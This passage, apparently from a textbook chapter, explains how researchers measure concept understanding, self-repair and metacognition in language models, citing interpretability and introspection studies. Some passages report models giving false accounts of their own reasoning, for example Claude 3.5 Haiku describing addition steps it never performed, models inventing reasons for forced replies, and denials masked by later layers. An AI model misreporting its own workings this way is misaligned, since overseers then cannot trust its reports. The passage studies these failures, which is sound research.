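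Part of this repair comes from rescaling and is unrelated to concepts. Just before producing its scores, a model divides its activations by their overall size. Deleting a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the deletion makes the other contributions 2% larger. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5, or 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the deleted head. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

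### Backups and counterweights

A component can also look like a backup when it was counteracting the deleted one. Suppose one component adds 1 to a word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later component seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, but it only stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this.

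Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the main explanation of self-repair. On their scale, a later component's contribution to the answer should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the deleted signal and γ is a fixed number. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the normal network (λ = 1) and 0.5 once the signal is gone (λ = 0). It seems to have switched sides, but γ is the same throughout. A true backup would do little until the signal became weak enough, then start to contribute.

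To test for a sudden switch, the researchers fitted a line to each component's contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was about 9% of the component's range. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 did the opposite, making the loss worse. The evidence against a sudden switch seems good for this task, but the researchers chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

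*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights only partly explain how a model compensates for a deletion. As researchers removed ten attention heads from the language model Pythia-410M one at a time, the heads that had been suppressing their output gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights would. Other heads, acting as backups, contributed more after all ten were deleted. But these backup heads barely responded when the researchers blocked only their direct input from the deleted heads, so they must have been responding at least partly to changes that reached them by other routes.

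Self-repair is therefore weak evidence that a network has a second representation of a concept. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the missing features or only restore the score. An assessor could find out by training a probe for the concept on the later layers, before and after the deletion, and then intervening on any representation this reveals.

### Finding a second route

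If a network does have two routes to an answer, deleting either one alone may show very little, as with "female relative" in the example above. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for components that become important only after another deletion. For a component u and a set S of components that the researcher has already chosen, their score is

growth = effect of deleting u when S is missing − effect of deleting u when S is present.

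A backup for S might have an effect of 0.02 in the normal network and 0.40 once S is missing, a growth of 0.38. A component with an effect of 0.30 in both cases has a growth of 0, so it is important but isn't a backup for S.

One test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that supply the name and eight that back them up. With all the heads intact, the model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Deleting the three main heads changed this gap by only 0.28. Deleting all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from deleting each one separately.

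The growth score identified the eight backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. The best method that used only the normal network reached 0.67. As an unusually strict control, Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in the damage they caused, the change in the model's output and their depth in the network. Deleting these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

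Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant until the main heads are gone. Ahmad and colleagues found, on the same task, that seven of the ten heads they could test had been opposing the answer. The growth score can't distinguish these explanations, because it would be positive for a component that switched on and for many that stopped opposing the answer. In either case, an assessor who deleted only the three main heads would seriously underestimate how much the model relies on them.

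### Concepts that return after retraining

Lo and colleagues trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, pruned the half of the neurons most associated with place names, and then retrained the models for eight passes through the data. The scores below are F1 over all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of names it finds.

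| Model and deletion | Before | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely, and most of the recovery came in the first two passes. Lo and colleagues also found that the concept seemed to move between layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most associated with place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

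The paper shows convincingly that these models can regain a lost ability, but it is much less clear that they lost and regained the concept of a place. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by about 95% for place names and 96% for all names together, so the deletion was hardly specific to places. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons, so the specific loss by the formula above is 0.219 − 0.385, or about −0.17. Lo and colleagues attribute this to random neurons not capturing coherent concepts, but if the place-name neurons had been essential to the task, pruning them should have done more damage than random pruning.

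The evidence that the concept moved has a similar weakness. The measure ranks each neuron against the others in the same network, so some neurons will always rank highest, even in a network that has lost the concept. Pruning also removed the highest-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layer, which could by itself shift the top of the ranking to earlier layers. The results for DistilGPT2 are especially uncertain, because one table gives 26% for the last layer of the original model and another gives 7%. Intervening on the neurons in layer 4 of DistilBERT would better test whether the retrained model uses them to recognise places.

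### Why an ability comes back

In the invented example, retraining raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, when the original was 0.92:

recovery = (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (0.92 − 0.60) = 0.94, or 94%.

Three simpler explanations each need their own control before we can conclude that the other concepts were connected well enough for the network to rebuild the missing one.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
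|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: another part of the network already had the concept | Before retraining, find the components that became more important after the deletion and delete them too | Accuracy falls well below 0.60, and recovery becomes much slower |
| Incomplete deletion: traces remained in the part that the researcher targeted | Before retraining, train new probes, including non-linear ones, on that part | The probes still find the concept there, and do much better than on random labels |
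| Fresh learning: the new training data taught the concept again | Retrain one copy without any examples of the concept | Accuracy stays close to 0.60 |

The last control also helps test the other two explanations. If the copy reaches 0.88 without seeing any examples of the concept, the network must have kept most of what it needed, and the first two controls can show where. If it reaches only 0.64, most of the recovery came from the examples. More than one explanation can be true, so an assessor should run all three controls. The pruned weights also have to stay at zero during retraining, or the same neurons may learn the concept again.

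Fresh learning is a serious possibility in the study by Lo and colleagues. They retrained the models on the dataset they had first learned the task from, and its English training set has 7,140 labelled place names. After retraining, DistilGPT2 scored higher than it had before pruning, a recovery of about 250%. It had originally trained for only three passes, so it probably still had a lot to learn. Training an unpruned copy for the same eight extra passes would show how much of the improvement was unrelated to recovery.

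Learning speed can help distinguish relearning a concept from learning it for the first time. A researcher could train a second network that has never had the concept, then compare how quickly it and the network with the deletion improve on the same data. The second network needs to match the first in everything else it has learned. A network that has lost "aunt" but kept "parent" and "sister" can combine those two concepts, so it should learn "aunt" faster than a network that lacks all three, even if the deletion left no trace of "aunt".

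## Measuring what the system knows about its own knowledge

A person who has forgotten what "aunt" means will usually notice when asked about aunts, but a network that has lost the concept may go on answering such questions as confidently as before. Noticing the gap takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A wrong answer does less harm if the system warns the people relying on it that the answer may be wrong.

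Metacognition includes at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

| Ability | Procedure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a fitting confidence | Ask many questions and record each answer with a probability that it is right | Expected calibration error |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones | Compare the confidence on right answers with the confidence on wrong ones | Area under the ROC curve, or meta-d′ |
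| Acting on the difference | Let the system abstain, ask for help or check its answer, with a reward that makes the choice matter | Improvement over always answering or never answering |
| Reporting an internal state | Change a state inside the network and ask the system about it | Correct reports, compared with false alarms when nothing has changed |

The earlier test in which a model writes an example and then judges it measures none of these directly, because the model judges finished text and could judge another model's text the same way.

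### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be a number that the system states or the probability that it gives its chosen answer. Calibration is the agreement between this confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers. To measure it, an assessor sorts N answers into bins by confidence and calculates

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and accuracy_b and confidence_b are the averages for that bin. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

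Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC, called ROC-AUC earlier) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two systems each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. System A always states a confidence of 0.7. System B states 0.9 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong.

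| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

B's 70 right answers have a gap of 0.1 between accuracy and confidence, and its 30 wrong answers have a gap of 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. A is perfectly calibrated, but it only needs to know its average score to achieve this. B is badly overconfident about its wrong answers, but its confidence separates all of them from the right ones. An assessor who has seen some of B's results can read 0.9 as "right" and 0.6 as "wrong", which removes the calibration error. Reinterpreting A's confidence in this way would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is therefore better evidence than calibration that a system knows which of its answers are right.

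The calibration error also depends on how the bins are chosen. If a single bin covered everything from 0.5 to 1, the error would be the difference between B's average confidence of 0.81 and its accuracy of 0.70. It would fall to 0.11 without any change in B.

AUC has a different weakness in that it rises when a test mixes very easy questions with impossible ones. Psychologists often use meta-d′ to account for the task's difficulty. The ordinary d′ measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of stimulus. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the system's confidence does. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so the system's confidence is less informative than an ideal observer's would be with the same d′.

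### What confidence can come from

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models' answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers were also able to train models to predict whether the models knew an answer. In the same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and its stated confidence remained moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question. Both studies showed that a model's confidence can be informative, but the models they tested are now four years old.

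They also leave open where the confidence comes from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) recounts a case study of one language model in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seemed to work separately from the one for retrieving facts about it. Such a model might be confident about a politician's date of birth because it recognises the politician's name, whether or not it can retrieve the date.

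Fluent reasoning also doesn't show that a model has good grounds for confidence. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compares 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people reasoned incorrectly, they became less coherent and commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong, so a reader would have had less warning of the mistake.

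### Acting on uncertainty

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. System A answers everything and scores 70 − 30 = 40. System B could score 70 by abstaining whenever its confidence is 0.6. But if B treats 0.6 as its actual chance of being right, it will answer those questions too, because 0.6 is above 0.5, and also score 40.

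A system can also abstain for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. For example, a developer might train it to decline all medical questions, including those it would answer correctly. Abstentions are evidence that a system knows the limits of its knowledge only if they are concentrated on questions it would get wrong. To check this, the assessor has to find out what the system would have answered.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measures what models know about their own knowledge, using a method adapted from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence in words. In the Delegate Game, a model first takes a test to establish which questions it can answer. It then sees the questions again and chooses whether to answer each one or pass it to a teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many right as possible. A record of the teammate's earlier answers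 shows how reliable it is.

A model could do well by passing on questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly a model's decision to answer correlated with its earlier success after controlling for topic, answer type, question length and similar features. Where possible, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3 out of a possible 1. Few models had a clearly positive result on all four sets.

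Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can get a question right by luck. Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With this measure the best model reached nearly 0.5, so some models seem to act on an internal signal of uncertainty. But the surface features often predicted the decisions at least as well, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

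Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. This result may partly reflect tendencies learned in training. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more often than they should have, and some models hardly delegated even to a teammate that was always right. A poor score in the game could therefore mean that a model has no useful signal of what it knows, or that it has one but doesn't use it.

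Ackerman's second test asks whether a model can tell what it would answer. In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the first test, but not the answer it gave, and is told to choose a different answer because the first was wrong. A model that can predict its own first answer should avoid it. Some answers change anyway, so Ackerman compared the result with a neutral request to answer again:

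normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) ÷ (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral request and 60% in the game, the lift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. A model could also raise its score by guessing, picking implausible answers or adding noise to its choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that didn't fit any of these strategies on either set of multiple-choice questions. These models weren't the best at delegating, so knowing that one has an answer seems to be separate from knowing what the answer is.

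All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The newer models in Ackerman's sample generally did better, so their successors may well improve further. He did not run the games with people.

### Learning to report an activation

Behaviour in these games only suggests that there is an internal signal. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn to report a signal that researchers choose. The method resembles neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it.

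The researchers picked a direction in a layer of the network and measured how far each of many sentences about moral or immoral behaviour moved the activations along it. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to this measurement. The model was given a list of labelled sentences and then had to label a new one. Llama-3.1-8B improved as the list got longer. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour, and it did better on directions that accounted for much of the variation in its activations than on those that accounted for little. Its score stayed well below the best that its activations would have allowed. The researchers conclude that the model can monitor only a small part of its internal activity.

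The models could also shift their activations toward a requested label. The effect was much larger when they wrote their own sentences, since a model can produce "moral" activations by writing about a good deed. A smaller effect remained when the sentence was fixed in advance, which is better evidence of internal control.

The labelling task less clearly requires a model to monitor itself. Lindsey objects that the model may pick up on the meaning of the labelled sentences. If the sentences about stealing have the label 1, a model can give the same label to a new sentence about stealing without monitoring its activations. The activations depend on the sentence, so the labels may be predictable from the words even when the direction has no obvious meaning. A useful control would give the same task to a different model. If that model predicted the labels equally well, the first model would have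 no special access to its own states.

### Reporting an inserted concept

Lindsey avoids this problem by inserting a concept that isn't in the text. In experiments that Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced in October 2025, he recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey has four requirements for introspective awareness:

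- the report is accurate;
- it would change if the internal state were different;
- the influence is internal, so the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own output;
- the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just feel a pull towards saying "bread".

A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it detected a thought and only then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of Anthropic's publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, although a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result.

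Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. They did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no". Random directions had to be injected much more strongly than concepts before the model detected them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. These controls support the first three requirements. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

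Another of his experiments tests whether a model uses such a state without being asked about it. The researcher forces the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether it meant to. The model usually says it was an accident. If the researcher has injected the concept of bread earlier in the text, the model is more likely to say the reply was intentional and to invent a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply doesn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check something like its earlier intention, but a researcher can plant a false one.

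### Detecting something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without injection, but one model had only 30 such trials and the other only 50. The percentages below cover coherent responses, at the best layer for each measure.

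| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses at the injected concept were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, they should often have guessed something close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, when a model names the concept correctly, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

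Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, its ability to name the concept improved more than its ability to detect the injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it named the concept correctly much less often.

Their controls also show that this kind of experiment can easily mislead. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes" in that setting. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The researchers found evidence of introspection only where reports about the injection were more common than these false claims. The models' denials could also be wrong. When they denied noticing anything, their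 middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, but the later layers suppressed that answer.

The result may not apply to every kind of introspection. In Lindsey's forced-reply experiment, the injected concept had to match the word, so at least some mechanism in Claude was sensitive to content. That experiment also worked best at a different layer from the detection test, which suggests the two tasks rely on different mechanisms.

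Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and attributed the ability largely to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The base models in Lindsey's study had too many false alarms to show any net ability, so results for one version of a model may not hold for another. Models can also fail at other monitoring tasks that look simple. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could not detect the length of its own reasoning, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026).

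The distinction between detecting a concept and naming it matters a great deal for measuring understanding, because a detector that responds the same way to "justice" and "bread" gives no information about whether the system understands either.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. For each layer the researchers calculate

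J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer),

over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each text. Applying J to a layer's activations and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of what the model is disposed to say. The averaging should remove effects that occur in only one context.

For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, but "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 such prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping concepts this way produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

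The researchers then split each concept's representation into a part that a few of these word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 6 or 7% of the variance. Yet when they asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, replacing this part with another item's put that other item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%.

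The method looks for directions that affect what the model says, so it is unsurprising that they matter for naming. Experiments that compare reporting with other uses of the same information are more informative. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped its activity for "Spanish" with activity for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

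Another experiment used text broken into lines of similar length. To continue the text, the model had to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the activity for numbers didn't affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65.

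These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the difference between tasks was large. They show that a model can reliably use information through a route that its reports don't depend on. Behavioural tests can have the reverse problem and miss the loss of an ability. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word directions, the model's scores on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero.

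The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the main results come from Anthropic's own models. *J-Space*, a walk-through published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is far from a full replication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they exchanged questions with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly because of that exchange. Their commentary is therefore closer to peer review than to an independent test.

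### Metacognition without understanding

A system can have excellent metacognition about a concept it doesn't understand. Suppose a model gets only 10 of 100 questions about Nash equilibria right, and states a confidence of 0.9 on those 10 and 0.05 on the rest. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 1), and its calibration error is small (0.055). This makes the model safer to use, but it still fails on 90% of the questions.

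Confidence can also follow the topic instead of the answer. Suppose a system answers 50 questions about haikus and 50 about Nash equilibria:

| Topic | Right | Wrong | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haikus | 45 | 5 | 0.9 on every question |
| Nash equilibria | 25 | 25 | 0.5 on every question |

The calibration error is 0. The AUC over all 100 questions is 0.74, because most of the right answers are about haikus and most of the wrong ones are about Nash equilibria. Within either topic the AUC is 0.5, so the system's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The system may have learned only that poetry is an easier subject for it than game theory.

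Conversely, a system can use a concept well without accurately reporting how it does so. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly. One of the mechanisms the model used estimated that the sum was near 92, but when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described steps it had not carried out. People can also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. A false report counts against the system's self-knowledge, and only indirectly against its understanding of addition.

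A failure to report an answer is also hard to interpret. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, interrupted Qwen3-32B after the first 10% of its reasoning about mathematics problems. The model was right on 34% of the problems when forced to answer immediately, but when allowed to continue, it was right in at least six out of eight attempts on 70% of them. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model knows the answer before it can say it. But the model may have worked out the answer as it continued, and it solved 82% of the problems when it reasoned from start to finish. The experiment therefore shows that demanding an immediate answer can underestimate what a system can do, but not that the system already had the answer.

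### Testing confidence about one concept

To find out whether a system's confidence reflects its grasp of one concept, an assessor has to hold constant anything else that could predict success. The questions should all concern that concept, have the same format and similar lengths, use equally familiar names, and be about equally hard for people. The reward for abstaining should also stay the same, because otherwise a change in behaviour might reflect the stakes.

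For haikus, every question could ask whether a three-line poem qualifies, with similar vocabulary throughout and the number of syllables varying. The assessor could then proceed as follows:

1. Ask each question several times in separate queries to establish how often the system gets it right. In Ackerman's game, models changed nearly 30% of their answers for no good reason.
2. In a new query, ask for a confidence or offer the choice of abstaining.
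3. Calculate the AUC within the concept.
4. Ask a second system, which sees only the questions, to predict which ones the first will get wrong, and calculate its AUC in the same way.
5. If the network is open to inspection, weaken its representation of the concept and repeat the test.

If the second system predicts the mistakes as well as the first does, visible features of the questions are probably enough to explain the first system's confidence. The last step checks whether confidence depends on the concept. Suppose weakening the representation lowers accuracy on haikus from 90% to 60%. Confidence should fall by a similar amount on the haiku questions and stay about the same on sonnet questions that the system still answers correctly. If the system remains 90% confident about haikus, its confidence probably came from recognising the topic.

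Even a good result supports only a limited conclusion. A system that can predict which haikus it will misjudge has information about its own use of the concept. That information is valuable on an ability-based account of understanding that includes knowing when to rely on an answer, but the system still has to judge most haikus correctly.

### When a self-report adds evidence

A self-report adds to behavioural evidence if it contains information an observer couldn't get from the behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better. Song and colleagues later argued that models are better at predicting any model similar to themselves, and found no further advantage for a model predicting itself. A fair comparison therefore needs an outside predictor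 as similar as possible to the tested system.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, comes closer to what an assessor would want. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute mattered. In a choice between flats, for example, rent might count three times as much as size. The model could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. The researchers knew the correct weights, and the model couldn't have found them in ordinary text about how people choose.

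The same approach could help to distinguish two systems that give the same answers. Suppose one classifies haikus by counting syllables and the other by recognising typical subjects, such as frogs and cherry blossom. If every test poem has both properties, their answers will match. If the systems also reported which property mattered, the assessor would know to try a poem about traffic with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. If the first system accepts this poem and the second rejects it, those answers are strong evidence that the systems rely on different properties. The reports would mainly have helped the assessor choose which poem to try.

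A self-report can count as evidence in its own right once researchers have shown that changing the system's internal state changes the report, and that false reports are rare when nothing has changed. Users of commercial models need self-reports most, because they can't inspect the network, but they usually can't run those checks. They can still test whether a report predicts the system's next answers, and they should give it little weight if it doesn't.

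## Checking the measures on systems whose workings are known

Lindsey could tell which of a model's reports were accurate because he had inserted the concepts himself. Researchers can check the other measures in much the same way, by applying them to systems whose workings they already know. These checks test construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is meant to capture. If the property is the use of a particular algorithm, a valid measure should:

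- score high on networks that use the algorithm;
- score low on networks that don't;
- agree with other measures of the same property more than with measures of something else.

Suppose an assessor scores 50 networks on how clearly they contain some structure. The scores correlate at 0.8 with layer width (the number of units in a layer), but at only 0.2 with the damage from deleting the structure. The scores then probably reflect width, as CKA scores partly do. Psychologists would say that the measure lacks convergent validity (agreement with measures of the same property) and discriminant validity (independence from measures of other properties).

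### A network that learned to add

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 after a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, so 3 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

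Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz recount that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. Something has to keep changing the network once its training answers are right. Here it was weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights towards smaller values. Networks trained without this or a similar penalty never made the jump.

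Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. With modulus 7 and w = 2π/7, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Place each number n on a circle at (cos wn, sin wn). This puts 3 at 154° and 6 at 309°.
2. Combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine. The angles add up to 463°, which is the same as 103°, the position of 2.
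3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), and choose the highest.

For 3 + 6, the right answer, 2, scores cos(2π(9 − 2)/7) = 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. The network widens this small gap by using several circles. On circle k, each step from one number to the next is k times as large, so w becomes 2πk/7.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
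| Score from circle 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total from circles 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The real network used five of the 56 possible circles, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. A sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This sum was slightly better at addition than the network.

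This makes the network a good test case, although nobody wrote the algorithm into it. Researchers inferred the algorithm from fitted formulas and ablations, so a new measure based on similar methods might agree with their conclusions because it is subject to the same errors.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Nanda and colleagues also followed the algorithm through training with two measures of loss (the network's error, which falls as it gives the right answer more probability). They calculated restricted loss by keeping only the key frequencies in the network's output, and excluded loss by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs. Removing a few frequencies should raise the loss a lot if the network calculates its answers, but only a little if it has memorised them.

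| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The algorithm forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised answers disappear |

After 9,000 passes, the network had the algorithm largely in place, but its accuracy on new pairs was poor because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers were acting as noise. An assessor who tested it on new pairs at that point would probably have concluded that it had only memorised. Dr Decode and Dr Benchmark would disagree about this network too, because it already had much of the internal structure that a model-based account looks for but almost none of the ability.

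Researchers can calculate the two measures only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses, which seriously limits the measures' practical use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random differences at the start of training help some components dominate. An assessor therefore can't reuse one network's list of frequencies for another.

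### The other measures on the same network

After grokking, the network's accuracy on new pairs is strong evidence against memorisation. Looking up the training pairs in a table and guessing the rest would get only about 1% of new pairs right. Adding a rule that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter would raise this to about 30%, since the entry for 3 + 6 would also answer 6 + 3. The test also measures compositional generalisation, since each number appears in about 34 training pairs in each position and every test pair is a new combination.

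Measures of dependence also work well here. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activations that closely matched cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), the values from step two. Keeping only these ten directions, two for each key frequency, halved the loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the loss from guessing (about 4.73). An interchange intervention could test the step more directly. With modulus 7, copying these values from a run on 3 + 6 into a run on 1 + 4 should change the answer from 5 to 2.

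Tree reconstruction error gives the wrong result if the assessor chooses addition to combine the parts. For any a, the average position of a + b over every b is the centre of the circle. So no vectors for the separate numbers can predict the position of a sum better than always predicting the centre, which gives an error of 1, the radius of the circle. The error would be close to 0 if the assessor used the multiplication in step two as the composition function.

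The circular shape is real but easy to misread. On circle 2 in the small example, the numbers appear in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. An assessor who expected counting order, as with the days of the week, would reject a circle that works. The network's first layer also had a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, so one of its circles had almost no effect.

Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. Those 51 deletions are a good control because they are of the same kind. An assessor who measured only accuracy might miss the effect. In the example with three circles, deleting one reduces the right answer's lead from 3.5 to 1.6, but the answer is still right.

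The network has almost no metacognition. It can't abstain or report how it added. Its output probabilities could serve as confidence, but it makes so few mistakes that an assessor can barely compare its confidence on right and wrong answers. This doesn't count against the algorithm, because self-knowledge and addition are different properties and valid measures of them should be able to give different results.

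### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can have equal accuracy and equally clear circles but use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, while a transformer with fixed attention used a new one, the Pizza.

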